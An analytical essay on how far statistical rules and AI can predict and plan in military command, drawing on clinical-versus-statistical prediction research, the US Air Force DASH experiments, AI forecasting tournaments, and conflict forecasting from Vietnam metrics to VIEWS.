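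Some researchers propose giving machines more of the decision. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) describes a hypothetical planning suite that would almost instantly turn the available information into a course of action far more detailed than today's. Staff officers would adapt the plans and make the final selection. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes ongoing work at the US Army Cyber Institute to let commanders generate and simulate plans during live operations, which current command software doesn't allow. DARPA's triage programme aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the machine would also make the choice.

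Machines already act alone, or could, in a few tasks that require speed. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in its automatic mode, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without a further order. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes DARPA's AlphaDogfight trial, in which a program flying a simulated F-16 beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The paper suggests leaving the manoeuvring to software so that the pilot can think about strategy. These tasks depend on predicting physical motion, the kind of prediction that machines do best, so success in them is little evidence that machines could plan a battle.

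### Simple rules against experts

The longest-running evidence for letting machines predict concerns statistical rules rather than AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms an overall impression. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts in the same way every time. The rule may be as simple as a table showing how often past prisoners with a similar record broke parole.

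Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that tested both methods, on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a method as better only if it won by a clear margin:

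| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Rule clearly more accurate | 63 |
| About equal | 65 |
| Experts clearly more accurate | 8 |

On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the rules when they had interviewed the person. Grove and Meehl thought that the eight exceptions were probably due to chance and to information that the experts had but the rules did not.

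Algorithms and experts did about equally well in almost half of the studies, so "algorithms beat experts" overstates the finding. But equal performance is still a reason to use the algorithm if it costs less and works faster.

The rules need not be sophisticated either. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, the committee that admitted graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon rated applicants, and its ratings correlated at only 0.19 with those the teaching staff gave the same students years later. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Dawes then put each applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and quality of undergraduate college on a common scale and added them up with equal weights, and this total correlated at 0.48 with the staff's ratings.

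A sum this crude can beat a committee partly because it is consistent. Experts who see the same case twice often give different answers. Write a judgement J as a consistent part C plus an error e that is random, and so unrelated to the case or its outcome. Then:

**correlation of J with the outcome = correlation of C with the outcome × (spread of C ÷ spread of J)**

where spread means the standard deviation. If half the variance in an expert's judgements is random error, the second factor is √0.5, or about 0.71. An expert whose consistent policy would have correlated at 0.40 with the outcome then manages only 0.28. Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that this loss is real. He fitted equations to the diagnoses of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, and the equations generally diagnosed better than the clinicians they imitated.

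Experts also give weight to vivid details that predict nothing, and they seldom find out how their past cases ended.

An officer who inspects flagged vehicles inconsistently can miss launchers that a fixed rule would find. All of the detector's 140 flags meet the 10% threshold for sending a second drone, so a rule would send the drone 140 times and find 45 launchers. An officer who grew tired and skipped half the flags at random would find about 22 or 23. The officer can improve on the rule only by knowing something about a particular vehicle that the detector's prediction doesn't reflect.

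Meehl's example of such a case was a man who goes to the cinema almost every week. A formula rightly gives a high probability that he'll go tonight, until we learn that he has just broken his leg. But people who are allowed to override a rule tend to find exceptions too often. How well they do in practice, and whether combined human and machine forecasts do better, depends on how the people and machines work together.

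An early military application of this research came in the 1950s, when Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on judgement, redesigned the Israeli army's recruit interviews. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of how each recruit would do, and these impressions predicted very little. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, using factual questions. As he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better, though still far from perfectly. So did an intuitive score that interviewers gave after rating all the traits. The interviewers still supplied the information, but combining it differently improved the predictions.

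These results don't transfer directly to combat. The rules worked because researchers had many similar past cases with known outcomes, and because somebody had already worked out which facts to include. An enemy also has good reason to study a formula and change its behaviour to defeat it, which prisoners facing a parole board don't usually do.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, found that experienced commanders often recognised what a fire was doing and chose a sound action without comparing alternatives. Kahneman distrusted such intuition, but after years of trying to settle their disagreement, the two agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear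 feedback. Without both, the expert's confidence doesn't show whether the judgement is right.

Applied to military work, the conditions give very different answers for different tasks:

| Task | Regular cues? | Prompt, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring in a dogfight | Yes, because physics governs the motion | Yes, within seconds in training |
| Predicting when a lorry will need tyres | Yes | Yes, within weeks |
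| Reading signs of an ambush on a familiar road | Often, until the enemy changes method | Sometimes, at great cost |
| Identifying launchers in drone footage | Yes, except for decoys | Only if somebody inspects the vehicle |
| Predicting whether a brigade will counterattack | Weak | Rarely, and from very few cases |
| Judging how a war will end | Very weak | Almost never |

Kahneman and Klein thought algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations, not wherever intuition fails. In the first, the environment is so predictable that people err mainly when their attention lapses, which is a good argument for automatic missile defence. In the second, the cues are weak but real, and only a method that uses them consistently over many cases can benefit from them. Spotting launchers may be a task of this second kind if analysts can collect enough confirmed examples.

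Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for relying on an algorithm: confidence that it uses the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. Predicting a brigade commander's next move does not meet most of these conditions. The lack of feedback that makes a general's hunch unreliable also leaves a machine with little to learn from. The case for delegating to machines is therefore strongest for frequent tasks whose results can be checked, and it weakens as decisions become rarer.

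Planning falls in between. Planners can calculate whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach its target, but it is much harder to learn from experience to predict whether the raid will achieve anything. The main recent evidence on machine planning comes from the US Air Force.

### The DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of experiments in Las Vegas. In each, software teams from industry and the Air Force spend about two weeks building planning tools and testing them with military crews in a simulated battle. The tasks come from an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 choices. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, combined three of the tools.

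| Round | What the software had to do | What officials and participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | Recommend possible actions | Planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Answers in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options, accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate full courses of action | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of human plans that took about 19 minutes |
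| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time one crew had needed for one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | Benefits described in general terms, without viability figures |

The machines were faster, but estimates of the gain vary with the source and what was measured. For DASH-2, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports times of under ten seconds and 30 times as many options. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Ohlund puts the gain in speed at sixteen-fold. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, told reporters that the human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is one plan every 320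 seconds against one every 0.8 seconds, a 400-fold difference. The sixteen-fold figure may include the time people took to use the output, but officials haven't reconciled the two.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At one company's validity rate of 70%, 90 of those 300 plans would be invalid, and a commander who spent a minute on each plan would need five hours to find them. In practice a battle manager looks only at the top of a ranked list, so the quality of the first few plans is what matters, but the published figures describe the whole output. Officials estimated that a single fix would have raised the 70% to more than 90%.

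Claude also reported that some of the plans wouldn't work. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. A reviewer without detailed knowledge of sensors could easily miss such an error. Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, though he expected developers to reduce the errors if they had more than two weeks. His account is compatible with the official finding that the human and machine plans were similarly accurate, because the human plans also had faults.

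### How much the 97% shows

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools in DASH-3 took under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people produced.

The first figure is for the best of several tools, while the second is for typical human performance. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. Suppose seven tools each wrote 30 plans, and each had the same underlying success rate of 85%. By luck alone, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93%. This effect could explain several percentage points, but hardly a gap of 49. Comparing the best tool with people is reasonable when deciding which tool to buy, provided that it wins again in a new trial. We would also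 want to know how the best human team did.

The human score may reflect the test more than the ability of military planners. Ohlund himself listed the difficulties in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers set problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electronic signal, and deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews used unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, which the software retained but people partly forgot. A supporter of automation can fairly reply that a real war would also bring strange problems, stress and too much to remember. The result is therefore relevant to a crisis, but it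 doesn't show how the tools would compare with an experienced staff doing familiar work.

The winning tool also relied on its developers, who had cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. They probably did this before the clock started. If so, the comparison between 19 minutes for the people and less than a minute for the machine leaves out the preparation. A headquarters would have to repeat that preparation whenever the data or the commander's guidance changed.

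Air Force evaluators scored the plans. In the published accounts, the Air Force doesn't define "viable" or say how many plans were scored or whether the evaluators knew which ones came from software. Older research used a more open method. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a "Turing-test-like" validation, in which judges grade plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them. In another of the paper's experiments, a team of eight army officers planned by hand while another team of eight used software. The researchers found no sign that the software encouraged formulaic planning, but with only two teams they couldn't easily separate the effect of the tools from the quality of the officers.

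We also can't tell whether developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described. His example involved weather, which the DASH-3 simulation didn't fully include. Staff added the effects of weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team saw no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan can contain only true statements and still use the wrong sensor. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crews a good starting point.

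None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If the other 12 take an hour in total, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole process from 79 minutes to 61, or by about 23%. The advantage over an enemy would be much smaller than the headline suggests until tools also speed up the other steps. This is presumably why the Air Force moved on to combining them.

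In the MASH round, Captain Adam Sochia said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. Some of that gain may have come from the team's extra week of practice, and the developers had also been improving the software in response to the crews' comments. Practice could also explain some of the improvement in DASH-1, where, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided and then did a similar one with the new tools. A better design would have half the crews start with the tools.

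The Air Force hasn't yet closed these gaps. When Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop about MASH, the data analysis was still under way. Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates the latest round to July 2026. It reports that the round compared runs with and without the tools, and that the rules of engagement changed during the simulated battle. That is a harder and more realistic test, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

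Even complete and unbiased figures would not cover everything a commander has to decide. A plan can be viable, with enough fuel and the right weapons, and still not be worth carrying out. The DASH results are good evidence that software can draft plans quickly and fair evidence that it can do so competently, but they do not measure how well it chooses between competing aims.

### Machines against the best human forecasters

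Military plans also depend on what people will do, and the evidence that machines can predict this well has recently become much stronger. In forecasting tournaments, entrants give probabilities on questions about politics, economics, conflict and technology, and are scored when the answers are known. The people with the best records, known as superforecasters, comfortably beat every AI system until recently.

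Between January and May 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran one of the most careful comparisons of human and AI forecasters. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the AI systems couldn't see the professionals' answers. On a scale where 0 means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals won narrowly, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03. In the 2026 comparison, however, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

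In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places.

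Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring Cup and an AI system came third. The contest had only about fifty questions, and with so few, luck plays a large part in the ranking. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The spring comparison, ForecastBench and the Cup nevertheless point in the same direction, and the safest reading is that the best AI systems and the best people are now too close in skill to rank.

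These were live tests, which makes them more convincing than earlier claims of parity. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, explains that researchers had often tested models on questions whose answers were already known and could reach the models through training data or search results. Testing a military model on past wars raises the same problem, because its training data may include who won.

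An AI system that matched superforecasters would be useful to a headquarters, because most staff officers are not superforecasters. Given how overconfident the officials in the NATO-wide survey were, such a system might do considerably better than the people now making the estimates. One commercial system took five minutes and cost $8 to answer a question that might occupy a team of superforecasters for weeks.

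But a machine that forecasts as well as the best people may still be inaccurate. If events are largely unpredictable, people and machines may both be close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast them. Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect this to be true of geopolitical events and predict that AI will not forecast them meaningfully better than trained people. If they are right, the argument for delegating decisions to machines rests on speed and cost.

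Tournament and operational questions both concern events that involve human choices, and both require someone to weigh incomplete evidence and state a probability. Some tournament questions are directly about war. The spring Cup included one on whether the United States would attack Iran, and ForecastBench takes some of its questions from a database of armed conflict.

The differences between forecasting tournaments and military decisions are at least as important as the similarities. Tournament question writers choose events with a clear outcome and a deadline, usually weeks or months away. A brigade commander may have to work out within the hour what would count as an enemy withdrawal and whether one is about to happen. Tournament forecasters can search the news, company reports and official statistics, while much of a commander's evidence is secret, fragmentary or planted by the enemy.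 A forecast about an election in Nepal is very unlikely to change the result, but if a commander moves troops to meet an expected attack, the enemy may see them and attack somewhere else.

Commanders' questions also differ in form because they are usually conditional, such as "If we cross the river tonight, will the brigade counterattack?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts thought the systems had improved but were probably still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

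Even a good conditional forecast may mislead a commander, who needs to know what crossing a river would cause. Suppose armies usually cross where the far bank is weakly held. Past crossings would then have met few counterattacks, and a system could correctly forecast a low risk given that a crossing takes place. A commander who took this as the effect of crossing and ordered a crossing against a strongly held bank would be relying on a forecast based mostly on easier crossings.

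## The view that war cannot be predicted from past data

Several writers argue that software that learns from past data can't predict what a commander most needs to know, because every war differs too much from earlier ones and the enemy thinks and reacts. A forecast can be accurate about past river crossings, for example, and still mislead a commander about the next one. Some of these writers argue from logic and reach conclusions about command in general. Probasco and her colleagues argue from the properties of particular systems and data, and their narrower conclusions are easier to defend.

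*Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* traces the disagreement to two nineteenth-century officers. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general, stressed psychology and regarded tactics as an art, while the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini took a more probabilistic and scientific approach. The review places today's US armed forces nearer to Jomini and Germany's nearer to Clausewitz.

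### Explaining what has not happened before

The most sweeping argument comes from Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*. It depends on a distinction between three kinds of inference:

- Deduction applies a general rule to a case. If every launcher of a certain model has four axles, and this vehicle is one, then it has four axles.
- Induction generalises from many cases. If 45 of 140 flagged vehicles turned out to be launchers, about a third of the next batch probably will too.
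- Abduction infers the best explanation of an observation. If heavy tracks lead into a barn with no farm around it, perhaps someone is hiding a launcher there.

An abduction is a guess and may be wrong. *Creative leaps in theory* gives the example of a customer who decides from someone's clothes that the person works in the shop.

Hunter and Bowen argue that decisions in war require abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other. They conclude that more data and faster computers will not make machine learning much more useful in command, for tactics as well as strategy. American intelligence agencies had already noticed this limitation. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes their search for software that could reason from unusual troop movements to the most likely intention behind them.

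The premise about war is true of some decisions. When an enemy suddenly moves thirty launchers into one valley, the situation is new, and the commander needs an explanation. But a military decision also contains many small predictions, and many of these concern things that recur. Software may have to judge whether a vehicle is a launcher a thousand times in one flight, or predict when lorries will need tyres. The argument gives no reason to distrust software for predictions like these.

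The claim that machines cannot do abduction is harder to assess, because part of abduction is a calculation. Suppose a satellite shows an enemy division moving field hospitals towards the border, and an analyst considers three explanations. The figures are invented:

| Explanation | Probability before the sighting | Chance of seeing hospitals if it is true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
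| Exercise | 80% | 5% | 0.040 | 47% |
| Relief of another unit | 15% | 10% | 0.015 | 18% |
| Attack | 5% | 60% | 0.030 | 35% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule again, dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.085. An exercise is still the best explanation, but the chance of an attack has risen from 5% to 35%. A commander whose threshold for putting troops on alert was 10% would now alert them, but would do nothing if they had asked only for the best explanation.

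Software can do this sum, but the true explanation may not be on the list. If the enemy moved the hospitals as a bluff to draw the commander's reserves north, no calculation with these three rows will reveal it, so somebody has to think of that possibility.

Hunter and Bowen submitted their article in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and their argument was about "narrow" machine learning. A language model will readily suggest a bluff as an explanation, along with a dozen others. It learned to do so from past text, but knowing how a system learned isn't enough to tell what it can do. Experiments are needed to find out how good its suggestions would be in a real crisis. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, which seems to be true of Hunter and Bowen's argument. AI systems have also done well recently in forecasting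 tournaments, where some of the questions concern events without close precedent, and this counts against a strict reading of the argument. However, people chose those questions, so the tournaments don't test whether a machine could identify for itself that something needed explaining.

Hunter and Bowen regard undecidability as an even bigger obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such problems, and the rules of war are far less orderly. But the proof rules out only a method that never fails. People play *Magic* well without such a method, and commanders have always had to make decisions without one.

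### Boyd's "orientation" and an enemy who reacts

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reaches a similar conclusion, drawing on Boyd and Clausewitz. Johnson emphasises orientation, the step of the loop that Boyd thought shaped all the others, whereas popular accounts emphasise speed. An officer's culture, experience and current situation affect what they notice and how they interpret it. Thirty vehicles outside a mosque may look like a military convoy to a newcomer, while an officer who has served in the town recognises that people have come for Friday prayers. A developer could add the day of the week to the software's data, but only after somebody had realised that it mattered.

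Johnson draws on Clausewitz's point that people at war are acting against a living opponent who reacts, so nobody can be sure what an action will lead to. Small events can also have very large effects. He concludes that AI cannot effectively, reliably or safely complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He thinks confining AI to tactics won't solve the problem, because tactical decisions have strategic consequences.

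This conclusion is broader than the premises support. Johnson accepts that automation generally helps when information is good and the judgements are fairly predictable, as in satellite navigation and logistics. Sensitivity to small events limits how far ahead one can predict, but it does not rule out prediction. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless after ten doublings, when the error is about a thousand times its original size. The forecast is then useful for twenty days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add only 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or less than a week. Better data therefore extend the useful period only a little, but a forecast over a short period can still be good. Nobody knows the doubling time for a battle, but a staff can often predict that a column will reach a bridge within the hour, even if it has no idea where the column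 will be next week.

Johnson's comparison with people is also incomplete, because he gives no measurements of how often they succeed. He admits that human decisions in war are far from perfect, but says that emotion, culture, experience and luck give people "a sporting chance". Suchman (2022) does not share his faith in Boyd. *Imaginaries of omniscience* criticises military thinking built on Boyd's loop for treating the ambiguity of events on the ground as noise that hides a clear signal. If she is right, an officer who follows Boyd faithfully could make the same mistake as the software.

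### When the data do not fit the question

Probasco and colleagues ask what a given system is for, whether its data support its conclusions and how its users will interpret the output, without claiming that machines are incapable of some form of reasoning. A system can pass these tests for one task but not for another.

Predictive models can fail when the context changes. In 2020 models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. Software that measures opinion in one dialect of Arabic may be inaccurate in another. Software that handles complicated cases can also fail on simpler ones. Hunter and Bowen cite Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubts about the AlphaDogfight trial, where the software failed against a simpler threat because it had adapted too closely to complicated ones.

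Operators can sometimes, but not always, notice when a detector gets worse. Suppose the launcher detector is moved to farmland, where harvesters look like launchers, and now wrongly flags 30% of ordinary vehicles instead of 10%. Among the same 1,000 vehicles, it would raise 330 flags instead of 140, and only 45 of the 330 (14%) would be right. An alert officer might wonder why the number of flags had risen. If instead the enemy changes its camouflage, so that the detector finds only 40% of launchers rather than 90%, it would raise 115 flags and miss 30 launchers instead of 5. The officer would see fewer flags and might reasonably conclude that some launchers had left.

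Data about the most important events are often scarce. Meteorologists have enormous numbers of observations, whereas researchers who want to predict uprisings have hundreds of cases at most. Probasco and colleagues suggest that instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising, a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where observers saw certain indicators. That is an improvement, but the officer should also ask how many cases there were, because a system could display "90%" whether unrest followed in 900 of 1,000 cases or in 9 of 10. If the cases are independent, the underlying rate probably lies between about 88% and 92% with 1,000 cases, and between about 55% and nearly 100% with 10.

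Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This can work for missiles, aircraft and ships, whose mechanics engineers understand and can test. But a simulated crowd behaves as its programmer thinks crowds behave, so training on it may only teach the model the programmer's opinion. Real data can be skewed too. A unit with a good radio link may fill the map with reports while another sends none, and the enemy tries hardest to hide its most important weapons. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the later report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, notes that traditional intelligence work can be more useful in such cases, because analysts can draw on a wider understanding of the situation.

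The decision to go to war is among the hardest cases for prediction, because precedents are few and differ greatly. Just war theory, the tradition that asks when force is morally permissible, requires a reasonable prospect of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, disputes that a machine could estimate this prospect, and also doubts machine estimates of the risk of escalation.

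A program's scope also affects whether engineers can test it. They can test a program that only calculates what a sniper can see from a rooftop. Some early products based on language models resemble an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. Nobody can validate such a product for every question a user might ask. A soldier who gets good answers about enemy equipment may then ask whether the enemy will attack, and the product will answer in the same confident prose.

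Probasco and colleagues are far from saying that prediction in war is hopeless. Better testing or more data would reduce most of these problems. The exception is irreducible uncertainty, which remains however much anyone learns. After a million tosses of a fair coin, we know almost exactly how often it lands heads, but we still can't predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian claim that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation, and reply that this is impossible in most real settings.

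### A missile's impact point and an enemy's next move

More data can reduce most of the uncertainty about where a ballistic missile will go. If a radar's measurement of the missile's speed is off by one metre per second, an estimate of its position five minutes later will be off by roughly 300 metres. A few more seconds of tracking reduce the error. The missile won't change course in response to being tracked unless it can manoeuvre.

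An opponent can deliberately create uncertainty that no data or computer can remove. Suppose an enemy brigade can cross a river by a north or a south bridge, and has used the north bridge 70% of the time. A staff that always predicts "north" will be right 70% of the time, until the brigade's commander discovers the ambushes there and switches to the south bridge. If the commander tosses a coin before each crossing, nobody can predict the bridge correctly more than half the time in the long run.

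Few commanders are that free, though. The south bridge may be too weak for tanks, or the detour may use too much fuel. People are also bad at behaving randomly, which is why simple programs can often beat them at rock, paper, scissors. Software can calculate the physical limits on a brigade, which are usually the most predictable thing about it. Predictions about which of the possible moves its commander will choose are much less reliable, and they get worse once the commander suspects that someone is making them.

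Goldfarb and Lindsay describe enemies who corrupt an army's data or exploit its disagreements about values, but often an enemy only needs to change its routine. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted the mobile launchers from which Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iraqi crews cut their set-up time, limited their radio traffic and put out decoys. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study for the US Air Force, found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Most of what they hit appears to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker lorries that gave signals similar to a launcher's.

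Even very strong systems can have such weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that could normally beat any human. He slowly surrounded its stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board, a plan that a good human player would have noticed. Hunter and Bowen cite the episode, which supports their point about unfamiliar situations, although another program had found the weakness for Pelrine.

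### Counting the dead and grading the hamlets

American commanders in Vietnam had plenty of data, and much of it misled them. The war had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so they counted enemy dead. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there until 1968, wanted to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Units reported a body count after each fight, headquarters added them up, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, followed the totals closely.

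Officers knew that a high body count was good for their careers. Some units guessed, counted the same bodies twice or reported dead civilians as soldiers. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation may have caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977). About six in ten said that units often inflated the count, and only 2% thought the count was a valid measure of progress.

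A fairly small exaggeration can reverse a forecast. Suppose the enemy loses 10,000 soldiers a month and recruits 12,000, so its strength grows by 2,000. If units inflate the losses by 30%, headquarters records 13,000 losses and calculates that the enemy is shrinking by 1,000 a month. These figures are invented, but Westmoreland's forecast relied on the same kind of subtraction. His forecast would have been unreliable even with accurate counts. Pentagon analysts under Alain Enthoven found that the enemy started most of the fighting, so it could limit its losses by fighting less.

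In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that American forces had reached the crossover point in most of the country, while asking for up to 200,000 more troops. In November he told an audience in Washington that the end was coming into view. Two months later the enemy attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, measured control of the countryside instead. Every month American district advisers graded about 12,000 hamlets, using 18 indicators of security and development. Grades ran from A to E, with V for hamlets under Viet Cong control, and officials described people in A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure. By that standard, about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population was secure just before Tet. But an adviser might have dozens of hamlets to grade, speak no Vietnamese and leave after a year. Advisers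 relied on local officials for information about places too dangerous to visit, and those officials had reasons to report progress. The indicators also covered things an observer could see, such as attacks and schools, so a quiet hamlet might be loyal to the government or so firmly controlled by the guerrillas that they had no need to fight.

The grades affected where bombs fell. In a later version of the system, a computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number before printing. A hamlet that scored 3.49 therefore appeared as a 3 and one that scored 3.51 as a 4, although they hardly differed. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, compared hamlets just above and just below the cut-offs. American forces bombed those just below more often, and the bombing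 increased Viet Cong activity there.

Gallitelli cites the body count as evidence that nobody can reduce war to purely mathematical estimates, but it is better evidence of poor measurement. The arithmetic was sound, but the reports contained errors and commanders drew the wrong conclusions from them. The launcher detector could have the same problem. If a battery fires on all 140 flagged vehicles and reports every hit as a destroyed launcher, the detector will look always right in the records, and retraining it on them will train it to classify lorries as launchers.

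### Forecasting where wars will start and continue

Forecasts of armed conflict are easier to check, because researchers can publish them and then compare them with what happens. In 2007, DARPA began its Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which used news reports and other data to predict five kinds of trouble, including rebellion and international crisis, months ahead in 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, reported in 2010 that its forecasts were more than 80% accurate.

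That figure means little without a simple baseline for comparison. Suppose 40 of 200 countries are at war, and over the next year 4 of them return to peace while 4 of the 160 peaceful countries go to war. Predicting no change would be right for 192 countries, or 96%, but would miss every new war. A system with the launcher detector's error rates would flag 90% of the new wars and 10% of the countries that stay at peace. On average, it would raise 3.6 correct alarms and 15.6 false ones, so only 19% of its warnings would be correct.

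Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run VIEWS, probably the best-known public system for forecasting conflict today. It forecasts deaths in conflict for each month up to three years ahead, by country and, for Africa and the Middle East, by small squares on a map. Its organisers also hold contests, and PRIO reports that 13 research institutions contributed to the latest one. Entrants predicted battle deaths in each country for every month from July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the results (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024). They had to give a range of possible totals with probabilities. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco, Colaresi and colleagues (2025) argue that a single number hides the small chance of a catastrophic escalation, which governments especially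 need to know about.

The baselines are very simple. An earlier version of the article, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), describes one that predicts no deaths anywhere, one that uses the last known figure, and one that treats a country's past twelve monthly totals as equally likely. The organisers added the twelve-month baseline after the contest had opened, but one team of specialists had already entered a model based on the same idea, so recent history is presumably hard to beat.

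A standard way to score such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, explains why. For a forecast made up of equally likely values x, and an outcome y, the score is:

**average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|**

where x and x′ are two values drawn at random from the forecast, and a lower score is better. Take a country with no deaths in eleven of the past twelve months and 120 in the other. In a quiet month the twelve-month baseline scores 10 − 9.2, or 0.8, while predicting zero scores a perfect 0. In a month with 120 deaths the twelve-month baseline scores 110 − 9.2, or 100.8, and predicting zero scores 120. If the next year follows the same pattern, the totals are 110 and 120. Predicting zero wins eleven months out of twelve and loses over the year. A sophisticated model has to beat both, and in a country like this one it can do so only by giving some warning of the bad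 month.

It is unclear how far ahead anyone can predict war from past data. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a newer model with VIEWS over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. It uses six months because patterns that keep changing probably can't be predicted reliably a year ahead. A three-year forecast can still be right about a war that simply continues. The comparison may favour the newer model, because the VIEWS figures were live forecasts from a system tuned to predict over 36 months.

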